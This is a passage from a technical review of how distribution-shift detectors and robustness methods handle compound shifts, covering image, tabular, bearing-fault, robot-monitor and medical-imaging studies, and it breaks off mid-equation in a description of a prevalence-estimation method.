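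Pullu and colleagues found combined shifts the easiest to detect, which they attribute to the covariate and label distributions shifting jointly. At "10% perturbation", the median p-value for the pixel-by-pixel test fell below 0.05 with 50 or more samples. For knockout alone, the same test needed 10,000 samples, and even then it worked only when at least half of class 0 was missing.

The comparison doesn't support that explanation, because neither combined condition is a 10% shift at the 10% setting. One transforms half the images and has only the knockout at 10%, while the other removes nine of the ten classes and has only the image change at 10%. The rerun also pools the two conditions, so each median covers 20 runs, 10 of which contain only class 0. Those 10 runs could nearly bring the median below 0.05 by themselves.

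The results at 1,000 samples fit this reading. All three tests detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. A test that detected all the aeroplane-only runs and missed every other combined run would have a detection rate of 50%.

To attribute a result to the combination of shifts, a benchmark would have to run each shift alone at the same strength it has in the combination. It would also have to score whether a detector identifies each shift, not just whether it raises an alarm. In *Failing Loudly*, a test that detects the rotated images but not the missing zeros gets full credit for detecting a compound shift. An operator who acted on that alarm might correct the rotation and never learn that the label mix had changed.

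An alarm also does not show that the model is performing worse. Rabanser and colleagues split COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, so that the reference images showed each object from one side and the new images from the other. Their tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

### When the unchanged data change too

Benchmarks on real data can contain shifts that nobody added. Pullu and colleagues built a benchmark from a 137.5-million-row table belonging to Trendyol, the Turkish online retailer where most of them work. The table had no usable labels, so they labeled a collection of products positive if its pictures resembled those of a chosen item. Partway through the data, they began to replace this rule with one based on text, without changing the features. In the strong version, this flipped between 5% and 10% of the labels.

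The data was divided into 50 blocks, and each block, including its labels, was compared with a fixed reference. A fast approximation of maximum mean discrepancy flagged 80.4% of the blocks with changed labels and 3.2% of those without. In the weak version, where fewer than 0.6% of the labels flipped, it flagged none of the changed blocks.

In block 25, before the rule changed, the test statistic rose to about 20 times its usual level. The collections in that block were 19% larger than usual, and their similarity scores were 11–13% lower. The test had detected a real change in the inputs, but it counted as a false alarm because it wasn't the change Pullu and colleagues had made. This block probably accounts for the entire 3.4% false-alarm rate they report for most of the strong scenarios, since one of the 29 blocks before the rule change is 3.4%.

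The test on individual columns, by contrast, flagged every block, changed or not, because two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference and every later block. The gap in those columns was about 0.20, compared with 0.06 in the labels. If the benchmark had scored only the share of changed blocks detected, this test would have come first with 100%.

### How much accuracy a second shift costs

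*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures how compound shifts affect models and does not evaluate monitors. It compares 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using over 100,000 trained models.

Their simplest dataset consists of coloured shapes, and the model has to name the shape: square, ellipse or heart. Each image also has an object colour (red, yellow or blue), a background colour (orange, green or purple) and a size (small, middle or big), which makes 81 possible combinations. The test set contains all of them equally often. Jeon and colleagues create a shift by distorting the training set instead, in one of three ways:

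- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test. Nearly all squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, with 1% of images breaking the pattern.
- Low data drift: some values of an attribute are rare in training, such as a handful of red images among many yellow and blue ones.
- Unseen data shift: a value is missing from training altogether, so that the model meets its first blue object in the test.

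The benchmark combines two shifts by applying them to different attributes. For example, the training set might tie shape to object colour and also leave out purple backgrounds. Three types of shift and three attributes give 9 single shifts, 18 pairs and 6 triples, or 33 cases. Five such datasets give 165 cases, and three real-world datasets, in which several shifts occur naturally, bring the total to 168.

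The shape determines the label in every image, so P(Y|X) never changes. By the definitions used so far, every shift in the benchmark is a covariate shift, including the combinations. The benchmark combines several kinds of input change, but it doesn't combine an input change with a change in P(Y|X).

On average, accuracy fell as the number of shifts grew. Jeon and colleagues show these drops only in plots, and their tables average over single and combined shifts, so they give no exact figure for how much a second shift lowers accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the training method. ResNet18, a small standard image network, averaged 62.4% on the five controlled datasets when trained from scratch and 81.5% when pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Randomly distorting the training images also helped, with the best such method reaching 71.5% from scratch and 85.9%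 with pre-training.

Spurious correlation was the main exception to the downward trend. It was harder than the other two shifts combined, and adding either of them to it barely reduced accuracy further. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the harder shift dominates. They base this on the coloured shapes and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, because those were the only datasets where they could keep the training sets about the same size. In one of the other datasets, the training set for low data drift had almost ten times as many images as the one for spurious correlation.

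A floor effect probably explains much of this. A model that uses only colour gets 99% of the training images right. In the test, where colour and shape are unrelated, it gets a third right, which is no better than guessing, so adding a purple background can hardly lower its accuracy further.

Jeon and colleagues didn't run any monitors, but their setup shows how one could miss a harmful shift or flag a nearly harmless one. Suppose each colour and each shape makes up a third of the training images. The same is true of the test images, since only the pairing of colour and shape has changed. A monitor that tracks the share of each colour would therefore detect nothing. The colour-reliant model would also still predict each shape a third of the time, so a monitor of its predicted classes would miss the shift too, even though accuracy fell from 99% to 33%. If a third of the backgrounds also turned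 purple, a monitor that tracked background colour would raise an alarm, but that change had almost no effect on accuracy.

The benchmark also includes seven ready-made models that classify images without further training, such as CLIP and GPT-4o. They averaged 82.3% accuracy on the controlled datasets but 32.2% on the real-world ones, which contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumour slides. These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Their low scores are also weak evidence about compound shifts, because the models never saw the distorted training sets. The low scores came from unfamiliar images. After further training on the wildlife photographs, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 4.6% to 91.1%. The wording of the prompt also changed its accuracy on the coloured shapes by 37 percentage points.

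Methods that helped with one shift usually helped with the others, even if their developers had designed them for only one. If that held everywhere, operators would have less reason to identify shifts, at least for choosing a training method. It may not hold when P(Y|X) changes, which never happens in the controlled datasets. (For agents that learn by trial and error, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, also support compound shifts, and they too score the agents and not monitors.)

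### New classes in a new style

An out-of-distribution detector scores each image separately for how unusual it looks and flags those above a threshold. The usual goal is to catch images from classes the model wasn't trained on, such as a mountain shown to a model trained only on vehicles and animals. Researchers call the appearance of such classes semantic shift. It is an extreme change in P(Y), in which a class's share of the data rises from zero.

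Many detectors flag inputs when the model's confidence is low, but a model can be unsure about a pencil sketch of a dog as well as about an animal it has never seen. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that earlier tests either left out such sketches or treated them as inputs to flag. They introduced a setting in which the detector must accept such sketches and flag only new classes. The test data contain ordinary images of known classes, known classes in a changed style, new classes that resemble the known ones, and new classes that look nothing like them.

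This reverses the scoring in *Failing Loudly*, where a monitor gets credit for raising an alarm over blurred photographs of dogs, because the data changed. The full-spectrum setting counts that alarm as a mistake.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, applied the full-spectrum setting to ImageNet. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen new-class image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known-class image, so guessing gives 50%. None of the nearly 40 methods in the benchmark performed best on every dataset, and the researchers found the full-spectrum setting a significant challenge for all current approaches. Training on distorted images improved detection both with and without the style changes.

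A full-spectrum score depends on what share of the known-class images the benchmark's designers choose to have restyled. Suppose a detector ranks new-class images correctly 90% of the time against ordinary photographs of known classes and 50% of the time against restyled ones. Its AUROC is 70% if half of the known-class images are restyled, but 86% if only a tenth are. A lower score than in the standard setting shows that style confuses the detector, but it doesn't measure how badly the detector would do in a deployment with a different mix.

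*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives more direct evidence because it compares the two shifts at similar visual distances from the training data. Modern detectors were better at flagging artistic renditions of known classes than at flagging new classes, which is the reverse of what this task requires. A modest change in appearance was enough to cause errors, although it changed neither the correct label nor the model's prediction. After that change, three common detectors scored known-class images as more familiar than only 84%, 62% and 61% of new-class images.

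*OpenOOD v1.5* changes the style of images from the known classes but not the new ones. Fog on a real road would affect both. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore corrupted all of their images, using 15 effects such as noise, blur and weather at the highest severity. Detectors that rely on stored statistics from the training data fell to an AUROC of around 50%, which is no better than guessing.

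The information needed to separate the classes was still there. When Lee and colleagues used the true group memberships to find the average internal representation of known-class images and of new-class images, the line between the two averages separated the groups well under every corruption. The corruptions had moved both groups, and the older detectors were still comparing images with where the known classes used to be. Their method, DART, follows the groups without labels:

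1. It splits the first batch into likely known and likely new images, using the model's confidence.
2. It averages the internal representations in each group to get two reference points.
3. It scores each image in the next batch by its relative distance to the two points, and splits that batch accordingly.
4. It moves the points part of the way towards the new group averages, and repeats.

DART repeats this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise disturb different layers. It also regularly checks that the two points haven't swapped places. On the corrupted ImageNet data, its AUROC was at least 9 percentage points higher than that of any earlier method tested, and on clean images it was 5 points higher.

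That is a substantial gain, but the main experiments used an easy mix, with equal numbers of images from known and new classes in every batch. Many deployments would go for days without a new class. DART's rule for splitting a batch finds a dividing line even when the batch contains only one group, so its false-alarm rate on such days matters a great deal.

The hardest arrangement restyles every known-class image and leaves every new-class image clean. A detector that responds only to style would get every comparison wrong and score 0%. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test of this kind and reports strong results for its method, which checks whether the parts of an object fit together. The full version processes only about one image per second, compared with 89 for a simple baseline. A faster but less accurate variant processes 85.

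Progress on the standard full-spectrum tests has been uneven. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that its new method performed about as well as similar ones and worse than ASH-S, an older method that trims a network's internal activations before scoring them. Researchers still use the full-spectrum design. For example, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) adds three restyled versions of ImageNet to the usual test.

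Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to testing identification, because a detector has to respond to one component of a compound shift and ignore the other. However, it never has to report the component it ignores. A perfect full-spectrum detector would raise no alarm if every camera in a factory went out of focus, even if the model then misclassified half the parts. It would also miss the hospital's epidemic, because each new patient has a familiar disease and only the number of patients has changed.

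### Which component changes in natural data

None of these image benchmarks combines a change in the inputs with a change in P(Y|X). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that changes in P(Y|X) usually cause most of the drop in performance on tabular economic and traffic data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses real differences between places and years, for example by testing a model trained on data from California on data from Puerto Rico.

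They measure the components with a method called DISDE, which needs labels from both places:

1. Train a domain classifier to estimate how likely each case is to come from the new place.
2. Use these estimates to give more weight to inputs that are common in both places. After weighting, the two samples have the same P(X).
3. Compare the model's accuracy on the two weighted samples. The inputs now match, so any gap comes from P(Y|X).
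4. Attribute the rest of the lost accuracy to P(X).

For example, suppose accuracy is 80% in the old place and 70% in the new one, but 79% and 71% on the weighted samples. Of the 10 points lost, the 8-point gap between the weighted samples comes from the change in the rule, and the other 2 points come from the change in the inputs.

Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of places or years. Among the pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, 87% owed over half of it to P(Y|X). (Their introduction puts the figure at 80%.) They also picked out seven cases to show the range, one of them simulated. Splitting each loss by the published percentages gives these figures, in percentage points:

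| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy lost | Due to the rule | Due to the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
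| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0 | 11.2 |

The accident data clearly contain a naturally occurring compound shift. The change in inputs alone reduced the model's accuracy more than both components together did in Hawaii, and the change in the rule reduced it even more.

Liu and colleagues didn't run any monitors, but figures like these could be used to check a monitor meant to identify types of shift. A good diagnosis for Oregon would report both components. One limitation is that DISDE divides up the loss in accuracy, not the amount of change in the data. The zero for Bogotá means that the difference in inputs did no measurable harm to accuracy, not that taxi rides there look like those in New York. A monitor that reported a covariate shift in Bogotá could therefore be correct.

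The type of shift also affected which models did well. When Liu and colleagues simulated a pure change in age, a model's accuracy on the original group closely predicted its accuracy on the new one, with an R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). For the accident data, the R² was 0.04. The ranking of the 22 algorithms also varied from one shift to another, especially where changes in P(Y|X) dominated. Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that methods which help with one shift help with the rest. The results probably differ because their controlled shifts never changed P(Y|X). Identifying the type of shift therefore seems more important in tabular data than the image benchmarks suggest.

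Liu and colleagues suspect that P(Y|X) changes so often in tabular data because tables omit information needed to predict the label, whereas a photograph usually contains everything needed to label it. Their results for Puerto Rico support this. The model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it went wrong mostly for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language was the reason, so they added answers to a census question about English proficiency to the inputs, which reduced the loss in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

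Puerto Rico itself was the same, but once the data included English proficiency, most of what had looked like a change in the rule became a change in the inputs, which a monitor can detect without labels. How a shift is classified therefore depends partly on what the operator records. Which column to add also depends on the destination. When Liu and colleagues moved the same model from California to South Dakota, adding English proficiency brought no significant improvement.

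## Training on single shifts and testing on combinations

One way to build a monitor that classifies shifts as well as detecting them is to blur one batch of images, add noise to another, remove a class from a third, and train a classifier to tell the batches apart. Using only one shift per batch keeps the work manageable. Six kinds of shift form 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty sets, so training on all of them would also require batches for the 57 sets that contain two or more shifts.

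The other 57 may be the normal case in deployment. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), almost all real-world shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift.

A direct test of the team's plan would train a shift-type classifier on single shifts and score it on mixtures. A literature search found no such test, so the evidence below is indirect. Research on detecting and classifying shifts often avoids mixtures. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) puts one drift in each simulated run for simplicity, but acknowledges that real streams may contain several. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which characterises the kind of shift that affects an input, excludes label shift.

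### Bearings with two faults

The closest work to a direct test comes from factory maintenance. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify faults in ball bearings from their vibrations. A bearing can have a fault in its inner ring, its outer ring or its balls, and sometimes in two of these at once. A classifier of distribution shifts may also have to name more than one cause, though it diagnoses a whole batch of data rather than a single machine.

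Of the 33 bearings in the dataset, five are healthy, 14 have one fault and 14 have two. Vieira and colleagues compared two designs, both using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The single-label design picks one class from a list, while the multi-label design predicts separately whether each fault is present.

They first trained on two bearings from each of seven classes: healthy, the three single faults and the three pairs of faults. The multi-label design had an average AUROC of 80.5% across the three faults. At the same false-positive rate, its detection rate for ball faults was more than 20% higher than the single-label design's. The two designs were about equal on outer-ring faults.

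Then they removed every two-fault bearing from the training set but kept them in the test set. The single-label design could now predict only four classes, so it misclassified every two-fault bearing. The multi-label design could still predict two faults at once, most successfully when the inner ring and balls were both faulty, but its AUROC fell to 74.8%.

The 5.7-point fall probably overstates the harm from never seeing a combination. Removing the two-fault bearings cut the training set from 14 bearings to eight, and the number with each fault from six to two. Vieira and colleagues found that training on more bearings improved results on every dataset they tried. A cleaner experiment would have replaced the two-fault bearings with extra single-fault ones, but this dataset doesn't have enough of them.

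### Stacked image corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment on image classifiers in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*. Their models identify what an image shows, not how it has been corrupted. The training images were either clean or had one of six corruptions: altered contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation or a swirl. The test images combined two to six corruptions, applied in 160 different sequences. The three datasets were handwritten characters in 47 classes, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the faces of 388 people.

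They compared three ways of training, including pooled and contrastive training. Pooled training mixes the clean and corrupted images and minimises the average error. Contrastive training adds a penalty that pushes the network to represent the same picture the same way under any corruption, and different pictures differently. The hope is that a representation unaffected by blur or noise alone will also be unaffected by both together.

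The modular method treats each corruption as a separate thing to undo:

1. Train a network on clean images and freeze it.
2. For each corruption, insert a module, a few extra layers, and train it to turn the network's representation of a corrupted image back into that of the clean one.
3. Try the module at each position in the network for five passes through the data, then keep the position with the best accuracy on that corruption.
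4. For a test image with several corruptions, apply the matching modules one after another.

Mason and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of corruptions. For pooled and contrastive training, the pattern is as follows, where the ceiling is the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images:

| Corruptions | Possible sequences | Sequences tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Near the ceiling |
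| 2 | 30 | 30 | Far above chance, always below the ceiling |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | Still fairly good |
| 4 | 360 | 30 | Lower again |
| 5 | 720 | 30 | Rarely above chance |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | Rarely above chance |

The rows for five and six corruptions are weak evidence, since a person might not recognise those images either. The pairs are more interesting because the networks lost accuracy when an image was both colour-inverted and rotated, though they had learned to handle each change almost perfectly on its own. Inverting the colours and rotating the picture destroys no information.

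Contrastive training was only slightly better than pooled training. The modular method had the highest average accuracy in every group except pairs of corruptions on the face images, where contrastive training was slightly ahead.

To explain why contrastive training helped so little, Mason and colleagues use the example of one artificial neuron, with its activity scaled so that the maximum is 1. For the neuron's preferred class, its activity is 1.00 on clean images, 0.998 with altered contrast and 0.955 with blur, so neither corruption seems to affect it much. With contrast and blur together, its activity drops to 0.638. On the handwritten characters, how little the single corruptions affected a network's neurons had no meaningful correlation with the network's accuracy on combinations.

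The modular result is less solid than the paper's title suggests. Mason and colleagues trained with three random seeds and chose one for the main text "to report the most pedagogical results". With another seed, the modular method did substantially worse on faces. They attribute most of this variation to where the modules ended up in the network. Positions that give similar accuracy on single corruptions can give very different accuracy on combinations. So if a monitor is trained on single shifts, validating it on single shifts may not be enough to identify which version can handle two at once.

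There seems to be no direct replication. Two related studies support parts of the result, but neither establishes that modules solve the problem. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) had already reported limitations of invariance-based methods on combinations missing from training. Jeon and colleagues later confirmed on a larger scale that combined shifts are usually harder than single ones.

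### A robot monitor moved to a different shift

A monitor can also fail when a single unfamiliar shift replaces the one it was built on. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, an openly released model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. In a simulator, the robot completed its task in 57 of 100 episodes. When a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, it succeeded in 17.

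Mahato and Ren recorded the model's internal activations at every step of these covered-camera episodes, and fitted two monitors to recognise the steps just before a failure. One is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each activation. The other is cruder. It takes the difference between the average activations in failed and successful episodes, and scores each step by how far it lies in that direction. They then applied both monitors, unchanged, to episodes in which the camera image jittered. These are the AUROCs on failed episodes, where guessing would give 50%:

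| Monitor | Covered camera | Jittering camera |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.2% | 68.9% |
| Difference of averages | 65.4% | 63.5% |

The logistic regression's lead shrank from about 32 points to about 5. When Mahato and Ren included successful episodes in the jitter test, the lead disappeared. The logistic regression scored 72.5% and the cruder monitor 73.1%. So most of what the logistic regression had learned was specific to the conditions it was fitted on.

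A third test, with altered colours, produced no failures in 100 episodes, so a failure monitor had nothing to detect and its AUROC is undefined. This is odd because the same robot failed 43 times in 100 with clean images. The run would need to be repeated before the result could count as evidence that colour changes are harmless.

Even the 97.2% is probably too high. The fitting and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the monitor could score well partly by recognising familiar episodes. Vieira and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of overlap. On one of their bearing datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 54% on bearings that were not in its training data, and 87% on bearings that were in the training data but running under other conditions. The jitter episodes also shared their starting positions with the fitting data, so the 68.9% may be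 too high as well.

A good AUROC didn't make for a quiet monitor, either. Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean episodes, and the logistic regression still issued an average of 3.3 separate warnings per clean episode. (Some of these may have been correct, given how often the robot fails on clean images.)

Mahato and Ren never covered and shook the camera at the same time, so their study has no results for combined shifts. Their results do suggest that a high score on one shift is poor evidence of performance under any other condition.

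### How one shift at a time goes wrong

The most obvious cause of failure is an output that allows only one answer. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which exponentiates each option's raw score and divides by the total, so the results sum to 100%. If a classifier with six options gives blur a raw score of 4 and the others −4 each, the softmax puts blur at 99.8%. If noise is also present and also scores 4, blur and noise each get about 50%. An engineer would naturally read this as doubt about which of the two had occurred, even though the raw scores strongly indicate both.

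Some systems act on the single answer automatically. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) describes a detector that identifies the type of corruption in an image, then looks up stored settings for that type and loads them into the main classifier. This works reasonably well for one corruption at a time, and it raised a standard network's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 22.7% to 29.7%. But an image with both blur and noise would get the settings for only one of them.

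A strong shift can also hide a weak one. If heavy blur scores 8 and noise still scores 4, the softmax gives blur 98.2% and noise 1.8%. Noise gets a small share despite its unchanged score because the softmax probabilities must sum to 100%. This problem is separate from masking in the data, as when the hospital's falling prevalence cancelled out the effect of its faulty scanner, and from the tendency of the harder shift to dominate a model's loss of accuracy. A better output layer could fix the softmax problem but couldn't recover evidence that is no longer in the data.

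Blur can remove the evidence of noise if it comes after the noise. Suppose noise makes one pixel in a row 90 grey levels too bright, and blur then averages each pixel with its two neighbours. The result is three pixels that are each 30 levels too bright, and a detector that flags isolated jumps of more than 50 levels misses them. If the blur comes first, the noisy pixel stays 90 levels too bright and the detector catches it. Both orders occur in practice. A lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds noise, and software that shrinks the picture may blur it afterwards.

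Order matters even for changes as simple as brightness and contrast. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the brightness change adds 0.2 to each pixel, and the contrast change multiplies each by 1.5. Either change alone turns a pixel of 0.4 into 0.6. Applying brightness first and then contrast gives 0.9, while the opposite order gives 0.8. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, used this to attack image classifiers. Searching for the most damaging order raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with a random order. Ordinary deployment has no attacker choosing the worst order, so the effect of order should usually be smaller there.

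The harm from two shifts need not be the sum of the harms from each. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes satellite images from different regions and years. A model's accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from a later period, so testing on region alone would have missed the gap. In the same collection's Amazon reviews, however, the gap between groups was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar users.

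The last cause is the least obvious, because it affects monitors that allow several answers. Say a monitor takes two measurements of each batch, one for blur and one for noise, and each is either 0 or 1. Training on single shifts supplies three kinds of batch: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The monitor has to answer yes or no to "is there blur?", and at least two rules fit the training data perfectly:

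- Answer yes if blur is above 0.5.
- Answer yes if blur minus noise is above 0.5.

Given a batch with both shifts, (1, 1), the first rule correctly outputs yes, while the second computes 1 − 1 = 0 and outputs no. The training data gives no reason to prefer the first rule, because the single-shift design meant that no noisy batch was ever blurred. Noise was therefore a perfect sign that blur was absent, and a classifier that learns this pattern is still correct on the training set.

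The pattern produced by a single shift can remain recognisable when shifts are combined. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, simulated data streams and measured the change in the inputs and the change in a simple model's estimate of P(Y|X). Changing only the rule that generates the labels left the input measure flat and raised the P(Y|X) measure. When they changed the inputs as well, the input measure rose just as it had for an input change alone.

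This is evidence against the idea that a mixture looks unlike anything the monitor has seen, but it doesn't show that the monitor can identify which shifts are present. In these simulations, an input change alone raised both quantities, so a monitor that only checks which ones rose can't tell whether the rule has changed too. Barboza and colleagues agree that separating the causes of a compound drift remains the harder problem.

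### Three possible repairs

The easiest fix is to replace the softmax with one yes/no output per shift. If each output converts its own raw score into a probability, a noise score of 4 gives 98.2% whatever the blur score is. There seems to be no good reason not to do this, and the bearing results support it. But it only removes the competition between answers. The monitor could still learn the "blur minus noise" rule, and it still can't detect noise that blur has erased.

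False alarms also add up across separate outputs, as they do in any monitor that runs several tests. For one comparison, Vieira and colleagues set each of their three yes/no classifiers to a false-positive rate of about 16.6%. If the classifiers' errors were independent, and healthy bearings were no easier to classify than the others, about 42% of healthy bearings would get at least one false diagnosis.

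A second repair is to train on some combinations. One batch with both blur and noise is enough to rule out the "blur minus noise" rule in the example above. Six shifts form only 15 pairs, or 30 if order matters, so covering every pair requires far fewer combinations than covering all 57. A monitor trained on every pair might then also handle triples.

Hsiung and colleagues offer some support for training on combinations. They trained models on stacked changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, with each change chosen to cause errors. Under attacks that combined such changes, accuracy was on average 30% to 60% higher than with other defences. However, the other defences mostly trained on a single type of perturbation, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of seeing more types from the benefit of seeing them together. A team with six shifts would most like to know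 whether training on, say, five of the 15 pairs helps with the other ten, but neither this result nor the bearing study settles that.

The team may not have to collect real examples of each pair of shifts. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes training one model to turn dark images into bright ones and another to turn low-contrast images into high-contrast ones, then running them in sequence to produce images with both changes. Each model's training data needs to contain only one of the shifts. This makes combinations easy to produce, but it applies the shifts in one fixed order and can't reproduce an interaction that happens only when both shifts actually occur together.

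Modular correction, the third repair, looks the most attractive on Mason and colleagues' results, but applying the right modules requires knowing which corruptions are present. In the experiment, the researchers knew because they had added the corruptions. In deployment, that knowledge would have to come from the same monitor whose reliability is in doubt. If six yes/no outputs were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all six would be right only 74% of the time. In the remaining cases, the system would skip a module it needed or apply one it didn't.

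The modules also have to run in some order. Mason and colleagues tried a variant that uses a separate network to undo each corruption in the image itself, and found that its performance depended on the order of the repairs. It did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, though it often beat every other method on images with more.

The 160 sequences change only the input images, not the mix of classes or the rule linking images to labels. Image repair would not correct a change in either.

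### A bound with a term for each shift

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, address the case in which the class mix and the appearance of each class change together. They prove an upper limit on a model's risk on new data:

R_new ≤ R_old + Σ |π_new(c) − π_old(c)| · R_old(c) + L · Σ π_new(c) · W(c)

Both sums run over the classes c. R is the overall risk, R_old(c) is the old risk on class c, and π(c) is that class's share of the data. W(c) is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new features of the class, which is the average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other. L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement.

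The proof makes the changes one at a time. The first step changes the class mix while each class keeps its old feature distribution. The risk then changes by the sum, over classes, of each class's change in share times its old risk, and taking absolute values gives the worst case. The second step keeps the new mix and lets the features of each class shift. This raises the risk on class c by at most L · W(c), weighted by the class's new share.

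That last detail matters, because it makes the two shifts interact. Take the hospital's classifier again, which is wrong about 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and suppose this time that a new scanner lowers its sensitivity from 90% to 70%:

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Epidemic only | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner only | 10% | 70% | 88% |
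| Both | 20% | 70% | 86% |

The epidemic alone does not lower performance, and the scanner alone lowers it by two points, but together they lower it by four. This is because the scanner affects performance only on sick patients, and the epidemic has doubled their number. Testing each shift separately and adding the results would underestimate the drop by half.

The bound is loose even in this small example. For the epidemic alone, its label term is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, which allows the error rate to rise by two percentage points. The rate doesn't rise, because the extra errors on sick patients are offset by fewer errors on healthy ones. The bound adds the absolute values of these changes, so they can't cancel.

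The bound also limits the deployed model's risk, not a monitor's error in naming shifts. Computing its terms requires the class shares and the features of each class in the new data, so an operator would need labels. An operator who has labels can calculate the split exactly by dropping the absolute values and using the measured error in each class. Evaluated at the new prevalence, this calculation attributes all four points of lost accuracy to the scanner and none to the class mix. It complements DISDE, which Liu and colleagues used to divide a loss between P(X) and P(Y|X). This calculation divides the loss between P(Y) and P(X|Y), so it is better suited to determining whether an epidemic or a scanner caused it.

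Yeom and colleagues use the bound to justify a training method, RC-ALIGN, which pulls together the features of the same class from different sources. Their argument also needs a second theorem, which bounds the Wasserstein term by the sum of the method's alignment loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space. But a Wasserstein distance can never exceed the diameter of the space, and the other two quantities are never negative, so the inequality holds however badly the features align. It therefore gives no reason to expect that reducing the alignment loss will reduce the shift. RC-ALIGN may still work, because Yeom and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on benchmarks where both the class mix and the appearance of the classes change. Those results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

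## Naming mixed shifts in medical images without labels

The bound from Yeom and colleagues changes the class mix first and the appearance of each class second. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, use the same order to identify the type of shift. Their system removes any change in prevalence from the comparison, then checks whether the images still differ. It reports no shift, prevalence shift, covariate shift, or mixed shift, which means both. It needs no labels from after deployment. It also needs no training on examples of shifts, so it can't fail because its training set lacked combinations of shifts.

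The 2024 paper is a preprint, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing. A reviewer there objected that the submission described prevalence shift as leaving P(X) unchanged. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they had meant the standard condition, a fixed P(X|Y), which the published version uses. The method needs this condition because it assumes that sick patients' scans look the way they did before.

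### How the pipeline works

Roschewitz and colleagues combine existing tests in five steps:

1. Compare the new images with the reference set, using both an output-based test (one comparison per class) and a feature-based test on representations from a separate neural network. A Bonferroni correction covers all the comparisons. If none is significant, the answer is "no shift".
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs.
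3. Resample the reference set, which has labels, until its prevalence matches the estimate.
4. Repeat the feature-based test against the adjusted reference set. If the difference is no longer significant, the answer is "prevalence shift".
5. If the features still differ, repeat the output-based test. If the outputs differed before the adjustment and no longer do, the answer is "mixed shift". Otherwise it is "covariate shift".

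The pipeline needs the resampling step because it can't identify the type of shift just from which test detected one. Changes in prevalence also affect the image features. Lungs with pneumonia look different from healthy ones, so a higher share of sick patients changes the average image.

For step 2, the researchers use a method based on class probability matching, a framework that *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) introduced. Write p(c|x) for the model's old probability of class c given image x, π(c) for the old share of class c, and r(c) for the ratio of its new share to its old one. The method looks for ratios that satisfy this equation for every class:

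average over new images of [ p(c|x) / Σ r(k) p(k|x) ] = π(c)

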